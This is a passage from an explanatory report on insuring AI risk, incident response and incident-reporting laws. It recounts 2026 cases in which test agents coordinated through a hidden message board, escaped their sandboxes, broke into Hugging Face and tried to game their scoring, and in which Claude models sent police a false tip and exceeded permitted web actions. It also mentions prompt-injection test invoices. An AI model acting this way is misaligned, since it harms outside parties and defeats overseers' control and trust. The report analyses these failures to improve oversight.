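The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion it calls "absolute" for policies covering errors and omissions, directors and officers, and people who manage pension plans. It removes coverage for claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, over what a company says about its AI, and over a failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that Berkley's definition of AI is broad enough to include software that companies have used for years. The definition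 covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which seems to include a bank's old fraud filter.

CSIS argues that the word "alleged" lets an insurer refuse a claim as soon as a plaintiff mentions AI, however weak the allegation. I doubt courts would go that far. As Policyholder Pulse explains, they read exclusions narrowly, and an insurer generally has to defend an entire lawsuit if its policy might cover any part of it. Courts also resist readings that would leave a policy covering almost nothing. Policyholders can even argue that insurers wouldn't have needed an AI exclusion in 2026 if the 2023 policy had never covered AI. But these arguments come from lawyers who advise policyholders, and no leading case had tested them by July 2026.

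Some insurers cap what they pay for AI losses instead of excluding them. For example, a cyber policy with a $5 million limit might pay at most $250,000 for a loss involving AI. Buyers can easily miss this cap because the policy still lists AI as covered.

Exclusions for AI agents may come next. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting them, 11 days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In October a Verisk spokeswoman said only that the company was considering them. Existing cyber policies that define a "user" as an employee or contractor may already fail to cover what the policyholder's own AI agent does.

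### How many policies exclude AI

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

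Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG, for example, has permission to exclude generative AI but, according to CSIS, has no current plans to do so. Its spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, as many insurers do. Some approvals that look like a retreat from insuring AI may therefore be routine paperwork.

The most detailed count has the same weakness. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. One form filed in 40 states could account for 40 of those records, and a form can be in force without appearing on any customer's policy. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites the same count but describes the rollout of exclusions as limited in November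 2026. Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, describes a divided market with no clear standard.

Customers may limit how far exclusions spread. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage at Marsh, the world's largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions, though he conceded that AI agents create some new risks. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Marsh has an interest in keeping policies broad because it earns its money by finding cover for clients. But it also controls a lot of business, and an insurer that expects to lose customers has a reason not to use its new exclusions.

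### Can anyone insure generative AI?

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | What Jia and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
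| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | Faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and damage to reputation could be large |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the odds | Too few data now, probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know much more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how customers manage them |
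| Premium | It covers the losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, which is hardest on small firms |
| Limit | It is high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Society accepts the cover | Harmful or biased content may make it less acceptable |
| Legality | The law is clear enough to define the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

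They conclude that maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry are the most serious problems, though they call their ratings subjective.

The conclusion that generative AI losses have no stable average depends on treating the technology as a single risk. CSIS supports it with losses ranging from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and attributes them all to systems that confidently produce false content. But Arup, another company on the list, lost its money to fraudsters, and Anthropic settled over books it had copied. Insurers would also find no stable average if they grouped other losses with unrelated causes, such as burst pipes and bank robberies.

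Leung and colleagues avoid this problem by examining 55 threats separately. Using a shortened list of six criteria, they judge that insurers can cover hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes). But their reasoning is partly circular. They count the maximum loss as bounded because policies have limits, and pricing as feasible because several insurers quote prices, though those prices may be bad guesses. The only clearly new problem they identify is that the failure of a widely shared model would cause correlated losses.

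Information asymmetry is harder to dismiss, and the survey contains a sign of it. Companies that used generative AI most, or had already suffered severe failures, were the most interested in buying cover, which is the pattern adverse selection would produce. More than 90 per cent of respondents wanted insurance for these risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Actual sales may be much lower, because insurers paid for the research and respondents did not have to buy anything.

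### Four specialist policies

A few firms sell insurance specifically for AI. The "threats" column shows how many of 55 threats each policy was publicly advertised as covering, according to Leung and colleagues.

| Seller | What triggers payment | What the seller examines | Threats | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | The model performs worse than an agreed level | The model's error rate | 12 | $50 million |
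| Armilla | Legal costs or damages because a model made errors or broke regulations | The AI system, before cover starts | 30 | $25 million |
| Testudo | A lawsuit over the customer's generative AI | The model's provider, its use and the customer's business | 22 | No figure in CSIS's account |
| AIUC | Liability for an AI agent's failure | Audits and simulated attacks, judged against AIUC's own standard | 44 | $50 million |

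These differences affect how much a business like the appliance retailer would be paid. Suppose its chatbot answers 20,000 questions a year and gets 400 of them, or 2 per cent, wrong. After an update the rate rises to 5 per cent, or 1,000 errors, each of which ruins a $500 washing machine. A performance policy that covers errors above 3 per cent (600 errors) would pay $200,000 for the other 400 machines, whether or not anyone sued. If only one customer in five makes a claim, a liability policy would pay $100,000 for 200 machines.

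Munich Re has sold its policy, aiSure, since 2018. It doesn't cover errors within the agreed level, so the retailer in this example bears the loss on the first 600 machines. Payouts go to the company that bought the policy, not automatically to the people with broken machines. One version addresses this by backing a guarantee that the policyholder has given its own customers. For example, the seller of an AI tool for screening mortgage applications could promise lenders a certain accuracy and pay them if the tool falls short.

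Armilla tests a customer's system before offering cover, and has evaluated more than 500 systems. It covers losses caused by a model's failings, so it might not cover a loss caused by someone misusing a correct answer. AIUC certifies an agent against its own standard, AIUC-1, after audits and thousands of simulated attacks. It bases the insurance on the results, so an agent that can't meet the standard can't get cover. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs was AIUC's first public customer.

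Testudo, which began underwriting in January 2026, relies least on testing. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it could quote a price within an hour from a few facts about the customer's model provider, application and business. It scans American court records to see which uses of AI attract lawsuits. Its policy pays out only for litigation, so the retailer would have to pay for chatbot repairs and any voluntary refunds itself.

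Leung and colleagues worked from marketing pages and other public material, not signed contracts, and they treat their threat counts for all four as upper limits. A contract can cover much less than the marketing promises. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, so a strict reading of the black-box exclusion could leave the buyer with very little coverage.

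Additions to ordinary cyber policies also have gaps. AXA XL's, from 2024, covers companies that develop or run their own generative AI models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT, so it excludes most small businesses. *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Beazley has clarified its cover for attacks in which criminals use AI, but has left open whether it covers losses caused by the customer's own AI. Leung and colleagues found no policy that explicitly covers "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without permission.

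### One application, step by step

A hypothetical company manages rented flats, and its AI agent pays 40,000 repair invoices a year with landlords' money. If the agent pays a fake invoice, the landlord will want the money back, so the company applies for AI liability cover.

The underwriter starts by asking which model the agent uses, which bank accounts it can access, how much it can pay without approval and who checks its work. The answers matter more than the model's general ability, because an agent that can only suggest payments can do much less damage than one that can make them.

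The insurer then runs the agent on 20,000 invented invoices, in roughly the mix that the company normally receives. Some contain hidden instructions for the agent to ignore its rules. The agent wrongly pays 100 of the invoices. The underwriter finds that most of these payments went to payees the company had never dealt with, and asks the company to have a person approve the first payment to anyone new. When the insurer repeats the test, the agent makes 40 wrong payments.

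| | First test | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments in 20,000 test invoices | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong payments expected in 40,000 real invoices | 200 | 80 |
| Payments that staff fail to recover (one in four) | 50 | 20 |
| Expected yearly loss, at $3,000 each | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Premium, with 60 per cent added for costs and profit | $240,000 | $96,000 |

If the extra approvals cost $50,000 a year in staff time, the company gains $94,000 by adopting them and landlords lose less money, which is how proponents expect regulation by insurance to work.

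But the insurer measured only the top row. It took the recovery rate from the company's records, and if staff actually fail to recover half the wrong payments, the expected loss doubles. The $3,000 average could also be far too low if fraudsters learn that the agent pays $50,000 invoices as readily as smaller ones.

Finally, the underwriter writes a policy that specifies the model and its task and requires the company to keep logs and report any change of model. If the developer replaces the model in March, the January test results are for a system the company no longer uses, and the insurer has to test again or guess at the risk. If the company also lets the agent choose tenants, the policy won't cover a discrimination claim, because it covers the agent only for paying invoices.

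### Whether cover makes deployers more careful

Some of these conditions could change what a company does. Human approval for risky payments, limits on what an agent can access, and retesting after every model change all prevent specific accidents. An insurer can check each of them, and a company that wants cover has to comply before anyone gets hurt.

Few buyers face such conditions, however. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, writes that a technology company can buy ordinary errors and omissions cover with an AI clause added. The price depends on the company's revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, and nobody evaluates the model. Many of the insurers that do ask about AI ask only about governance, such as whether someone approves new systems, and cyber insurers have learned that a "yes" on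 a form can be weak evidence of what a company actually does.

According to Proeve, insurers may also prefer not to look too closely, because if they find a weakness in a customer's system and do nothing about it, the customer may later sue them. Customers worry that an insurer will use what it finds to refuse a claim. David Sacks, who sits on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could in some circumstances deny directors' and officers' cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That would give executives a strong reason to fix known problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them down.

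The specialist firms Armilla, Testudo and AIUC are managing general agents, which means they design policies and choose customers while other insurers put up most or all of the money. Such firms usually earn commission on the policies they sell. This is a problem for the theory of regulation by insurance, which assumes that whoever judges the risk also pays for the accidents. Armilla and AIUC also assess the systems they want to insure, and AIUC wrote the standard as well. The insurers behind AIUC can stop backing it if too many certified AI agents fail, but that pressure is weaker and slower than having to pay the claims itself. Munich Re bears losses on its own policies, which makes its tests more credible in this respect.

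None of these sellers has much experience of claims. A survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market found that their answers about AI were mostly opinion, because insurers collect little information on how customers use it. The most quoted number, a 978 per cent rise in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, comes from Testudo, which sells cover for such lawsuits. The rise is measured from a year before ChatGPT existed, when there could have been very few such lawsuits, and it doesn't show how many succeeded or what they cost. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI, but each professional may have hundreds of customers, so the share of customers with losses could be much lower.

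Proeve has seen no public evidence that test scores predict claims, and I know of no study showing that insured companies have fewer AI incidents than uninsured ones. A simple comparison of the two groups would be hard to interpret. Companies that volunteer for an audit are probably careful already, which would make insurance look effective. Companies that have had bad failures are also keener to buy cover, which would make it look harmful. The case that AI insurance reduces accidents therefore rests on reasoning about how its conditions would work and on insurance's mixed record in other industries.

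### What happens to companies and victims when insurers exclude AI

There is a reasonable argument that exclusions make people safer. When a policy covers AI losses without mentioning them ("silent cover"), the moral hazard is in theory close to the worst possible, because the insurer bears the loss without charging for the risk or checking anything. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that chose to use AI, which gives it a reason to test its chatbot or do without one.

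CSIS, by contrast, argues that insurers lose their influence over safety when they withdraw cover. It also expects exclusions to slow AI adoption, because many businesses treat activities they can't insure as forbidden.

Insurers that exclude AI lose influence over how customers use it only if they had some before. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. An insurer that has never asked about a shop's chatbot isn't making the shop more careful, so excluding the chatbot removes no oversight. Exclusions may still reduce the chance of oversight later, if insurers that could have learned to inspect AI decide they no longer need to.

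There is also little sign so far that exclusions slow the adoption of AI. In a survey by the software company ServiceTitan, the share of contractors reporting that AI had measurably affected their business rose from 17 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026, while insurers were filing thousands of exclusions for that kind of customer. This is weak evidence, because few contractors may yet have an exclusion on their policy. But an exclusion can deter only customers who know about it. Large construction companies employ people to follow changes in policy wording, while a small builder may learn of a new exclusion only after an accident, such as a deck collapse.

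A blanket exclusion also doesn't reward care, because a builder who checks every AI estimate by hand loses the same cover as one who checks none. Either could avoid the exclusion by not disclosing that they used AI, which would make it harder to discover what caused an accident. An insurer that charged extra for AI use but offered a discount for checking would give builders a better incentive. Trades Coverage found no standard policy on sale to contractors that replaces the cover they lose, though it has a commercial interest in publicizing that gap.

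I think exclusions are most likely to encourage care at large companies, which read their policies and can pay for the harm they cause. They hurt victims most when a small company can't pay, because no insurer will pay instead. If the hardware shop's insurer had attached the CG 40 47 exclusion, the owner of the limestone floor would still have a claim for $6,000, but only against the shop. A customer whose lungs were damaged by chlorine might have a claim for a hundred times as much, which the shop probably couldn't pay because its main asset is its stock of paint and screws.

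## How companies respond when an AI system fails

Whether or not an insurer covers the hardware shop's chatbot, somebody at the shop has to handle the incident response, which means stopping the chatbot from recommending acid and repairing it. If a customer had mixed the descaler with bleach and gone to hospital, and a newspaper had called, the owner would also have to decide whether to close the website, how to warn anyone who might mix the same products, and who should speak for the shop. That is crisis management, which means leading an organisation and informing the public while the outcome is still uncertain. Public relations has the narrower aim of protecting the shop's reputation.

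These jobs can conflict. On the first afternoon, a public relations adviser might want to call the bleach answer an isolated mistake, but the clerk reading the transcripts does not yet know whether that is true and would rather ask every customer to check what the chatbot told them.

### From the first alert to the review

Most guidance on AI incidents borrows from computer security. In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described incident response as a cycle, from preparation through detection and containment to a review afterwards. NIST's 2025 revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, treats incident response as part of a company's everyday risk management, because attacks have become frequent and recovery can take months. It also advises companies to act on lessons as soon as they learn them, even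 before recovery is finished.

The company in the earlier example has an AI agent that pays repair invoices with landlords' money. On a Friday night, a fraudster finds a kind of fake invoice that the agent always pays.

Suppose a company's AI agent pays repair bills for landlords, and fake invoices trick it into paying 30 strangers. Preparation happens before the incident, when the company ideally lists the accounts the agent can use, keeps the previous version of the system, and gives someone on call the authority to stop it. Detection might come from an alert that the agent has paid 30 new payees in an hour. Triage means judging how serious this is, since the payments could be legitimate if a storm had flooded a street and many homes needed plumbers. For containment, the company can revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to the bank account, or let it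 suggest payments but not make them. Correction means repairing the weakness and retesting the agent on the invoices that fooled it. Notification means telling the bank, the landlords, the insurer and the developer, whose other customers may have the same problem. In the review, the company works out why the agent could pay 30 strangers before anyone checked.

AI systems are harder to correct than ordinary software. An engineer can often trace a fault in a payment program to a particular line of code, but a language model's mistakes don't come from a single faulty line. If a company's AI agent pays a fraudster's invoices, the company can quickly block those invoices and still not know why the agent paid them, so a slightly different invoice may still get through.

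Triage goes better if people have agreed beforehand what counts as serious. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes simulated AI crises in which participants had no clear triggers for treating an incident as a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The invoice company could decide in advance to pause the agent whenever it sends more than $20,000 to new payees within an hour.

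### What a developer can take back

Much of the thinking specific to AI goes back to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), in which Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams asked what a developer should do if a model proves dangerous after release. They proposed that the developer could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, switch off a feature, forbid a particular use, or withdraw the model altogether. The milder measures matter because a developer whose only option is a full shutdown will hesitate to use it when thousands of businesses rely on the model. They also recommended that developers warn those businesses in advance that such restrictions were possible.

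Rolling back a model means replacing it with an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. It released the update on 25 April and changed the model's standing instructions two days later as a stopgap. It began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about a day. Some testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's measurements looked good and the company went ahead.

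A rollback changes only what the model does next. It doesn't undo what people did because of ChatGPT's flattery before the rollback. Payments an agent has made and accounts it has opened also remain. Restoring the old version brings back its faults, and customers may object to losing the new one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. OpenAI's decision had nothing to do with safety, but a developer recalling a popular model for safety reasons would face similar complaints.

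All these measures require the developer to control the computers that run the model. They fail once other people have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. About a week later somebody posted them online, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove every copy. The developer of a public model can publish a safer version and warn people about the old one, but anyone who wants the dangerous version will keep it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams excluded such models from their framework for this reason.

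### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. They got onto the internet through that server and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

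The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes on the server and reached the internet through it | Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the server | An alert led responders to the test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
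| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the server and resumed its tests |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board, got online again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in |
| 16–17 July | No part in these events | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
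| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | No part in these events | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, told Hugging Face and went public |

Hugging Face had contained the attack by itself and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, each company knew only part of what had happened. They made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

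OpenAI's alarms went off on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The people who responded traced the alert to the test, saw that agents were using the server as a message board, and let the test continue. The test may have misled them, since an agent that is supposed to be hacking looks much the same when it hacks the wrong target. But this was still a failure of triage, and more alarms might not have prevented it.

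OpenAI responded faster in early July, but its response still fell short. It took the server offline on the day it discovered the compromise, removed a password that agents had shared, and closed the routes they had used. These steps fixed the server but did not correct the agents' behaviour. The leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, and some of the agents came from a model that had trained while such a board was available. Agents got back online by another route within about a day of the tests resuming.

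Containment was also slow on 19 July. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI later locked away the weights of the whole family of models involved and stopped training models derived from them. It could do this because it had never released them. But it found and shut down one more version on 29 July, six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down.

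The first public statement, from OpenAI (2026), somewhat flatters the company by crediting its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the last known intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after the attack was contained.

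The statement also describes the agents as looking for the test answers. METR, working with the research group Redwood Research, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. A company that thinks its agents are stealing answers may respond by hiding the answers better, which would not make agents given impossible tasks any less likely to tamper with the scoring.

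OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe cases. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test kept running unless somebody decided to stop it. The company is also deciding in advance who may halt a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. It has restricted network access for research as well.

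OpenAI says its new system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the June alert came much earlier and did not help. The new rule on pausing looks like the more important change, if staff follow it even when a false alarm would ruin a week of work.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed most of this account of who knew what. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, but their agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' findings.

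### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, for cases in which its Claude models had accessed the internet during cybersecurity tests. It found some, so it stopped all such tests the same day.

Five days earlier, one of the company's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and no one at the company knew. The model was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a police form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description.

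| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic knew and did | What the police knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Did not notice the tip | Their website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it |
| 30 July | Disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems | Nothing |
| August | Found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed | Nothing |
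| 9 September | Reported that a far larger search had found no other case as serious | Nothing |
| 28 September | Found the tip and ended the test that had produced it | Nothing |
| 7 October | Told the police | Found the tip among their spam |
| 9 October | Published a report on this and similar cases | Called the delay "unacceptable" |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to report it, according to police dates given in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), so most of the delay was a failure of detection. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) says that Anthropic completed technical checks before giving notice, which it dates to 8 October. Nine days is hard to justify when one phone call could have warned detectives to ignore the tip. That delay did no damage only because the spam filter had already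 removed the tip.

Anthropic had made a serious effort to search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, followed by one of 481 million, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. But these searches were for break-ins and had started with tests that were supposed to be offline, whereas the model that wrote to the police had permission to use the web and didn't break into anything.

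Claude had not clearly disobeyed its instructions either. Someone had tried to list the dangerous actions in advance and missed one. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

Other cases in the October report are harder to blame on the instructions. In one, the same model submitted a form that Anthropic had told it only to fill in, wrongly expecting a confirmation page to appear first. In another, an unreleased model could not open the practice copy of a government form, so it submitted the form on the real website. A third model could not get a university's online tool to work, so it exploited a flaw in the website to run its calculations on the university's server. Anderson (2026),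 in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. OpenAI also named persistence as a cause of the July break-in.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) concludes that these cases had minimal effects on the real world. That seems fair, but Anthropic cannot take credit for the outcome in Philadelphia, where the police website's filter caught the tip. The police have not explained why the filter caught it.

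Anthropic ended the test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, and ITmedia adds that this will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work. The ban is crude and prevents Anthropic from testing how its models behave on the real web, but it does not require anyone to list every harmful action in advance.

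Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more precise tool that was already in use, an automatic check that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The check blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably would not have stopped the false tip, because it would not flag a model that is allowed on the web for filling in a form.

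### Why speed pays, and why silence can too

Suppose an update makes the appliance retailer's chatbot ruin 20 washing machines a day, each worth $500. Switching the chatbot off would cost the retailer about $250 a day in extra phone calls. Leaving it on would cost $2,000 a day in damages, even if only one affected customer in five claims, and the retailer would also lose sales as customers went elsewhere. It should therefore switch the chatbot off as soon as it notices the fault, even if no regulator tells it to.

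Now suppose it notices after ten days, when the chatbot has ruined 200 machines.

| What the retailer does after the repair | Claims | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Tells every affected customer | 200 | $100,000 |
| Says nothing | 40 | $20,000 |

The retailer saves $80,000 by staying silent. Liability and the worry about losing customers made it act quickly, but they now give it reasons to keep quiet. It would gain from telling people only if it thinks that hiding the fault would probably cost more in the end.

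Companies that hide a failure are sometimes found out. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year. It later paid American states $148 million in a settlement, and a jury convicted its former security chief of covering up the breach. We can't tell from public cases like this how often companies hide failures successfully, because those cases stay secret.

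Liability insurance policies usually require a customer to tell the insurer promptly about a claim, or an event likely to lead to one, and a customer that reports late can lose its cover. This requirement gets the information to the insurer, but not to the people whose machines are broken.

Downtime has mixed effects too, since it encourages a company both to repair a fault quickly and to restart before understanding it. Stopping OpenAI's tests delayed its research, even though the tests had no paying customers, and the company resumed them two days after finding that its agents had taken over a server.

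AI developers have a further reason for silence, because outsiders often can't see their failures. If Anthropic had not searched its transcripts, the false tip would still be in a spam folder. A police department publicly rebuked Anthropic because it searched and published what it found, while a developer that didn't look would have had nothing to report. OpenAI published at length on the Hugging Face break-in. The state of California has sued it over the incident, and so has a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, according to The Pulse of NH. METR's investigators wrote that they were conscious, while drafting and editing, that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stood by their conclusions.

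Hugging Face had less to fear from publicity, since it was the victim. It published a 23-page account of the attack in late July (Fortune, 2026), when OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own first statement.

### Rehearsing for a major incident

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold exercises on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

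The planning that Curi describes is mostly crisis management and lobbying. It deals with public anger and the laws Congress might pass after an incident, and its main activity is educating members of Congress beforehand. Companies have good reason to think about this, and legislators who understand the technology may well make better decisions in a crisis. But this planning wouldn't help an engineer find and stop several hundred agents. Companies may also rehearse that, but they have published little about it.

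Governments have run more practical exercises. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held one at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024. CISA did not disclose the scenario. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the finished playbook, which is voluntary, in January 2025. It covers how companies and the government can share information during an AI security incident.

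Sharing information sooner would have helped in July 2026. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked only whether OpenAI's data was safe, and the two companies didn't compare evidence until three days later. During those three days, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems.

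## How AI incidents are reported and shared

OpenAI chose to tell the public about the break-in at Hugging Face, in which several hundred AI agents attacked the company. California's law, the best-known American law on frontier AI, has required developers to report the most serious AI incidents to the state since January 2026. But Mission Local (2026) reports that a state official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators in August that this one "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

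News of a failure also gets out through customers who complain, employees who talk and journalists who investigate. These people often know that something went wrong without knowing why. The company usually holds the records that could explain it, but may be reluctant to share them because victims might sue.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

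| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
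| Near misses | Only the deception | Only the deception | No |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Who sees the report | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it on | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass it on | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
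| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The two states set a very high bar for catastrophic harm. Under California's law, as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a frontier model's repair advice ruined 2.5 million washing machines worth $500 each, the loss would be $1.25 billion, but the developer would not have to report it because bad advice is not on that list. A retailer that only runs a chatbot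 has no duty to report under either law.

Europe's definition is broader, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that it is based mainly on harm that has already happened. A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it promise to file a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

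The AI Act also has a reporting rule for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That rule will matter more to ordinary businesses, but according to CSIS, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

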